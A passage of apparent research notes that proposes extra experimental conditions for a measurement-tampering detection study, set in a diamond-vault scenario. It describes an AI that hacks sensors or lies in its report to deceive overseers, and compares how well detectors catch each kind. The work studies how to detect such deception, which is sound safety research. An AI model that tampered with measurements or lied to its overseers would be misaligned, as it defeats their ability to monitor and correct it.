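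An extra experimental condition would help show which of Redwood's two arguments explains the benefit. The copy of the model would learn to predict all three independent readings, but the detector would not be given information about which episodes contain conflicts. If the detector still did well, the benefit would come from how the model represents the readings. If its score dropped to that of the report-only detector, the benefit would come from using conflicts as labels.

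In these episodes the AI has hacked sensors even when the overseers see only its report, so that detector might succeed by noticing the hack. A second round should remove the sensors before training, so that the AI can deceive the overseers only by lying in its report. Comparing the two rounds would show whether tampering is easier to detect than a lie about the same diamond without tampering.

With 500 real and 500 fake positives, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.01. Differences between training runs matter more. Redwood's evidence probe scored noticeably higher when another team retrained it, so each condition needs several runs from different starting points.

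If three independent readings beat both the report alone and the three copies, redundancy makes sensor tampering easier to detect. If the related questions help just as much, lies have the same useful structure, and any deception that has to pass several checks is easier to detect. If the report alone does as well as everything else, the sensors add nothing, and the scores on the vault dataset are probably high because it is easy.
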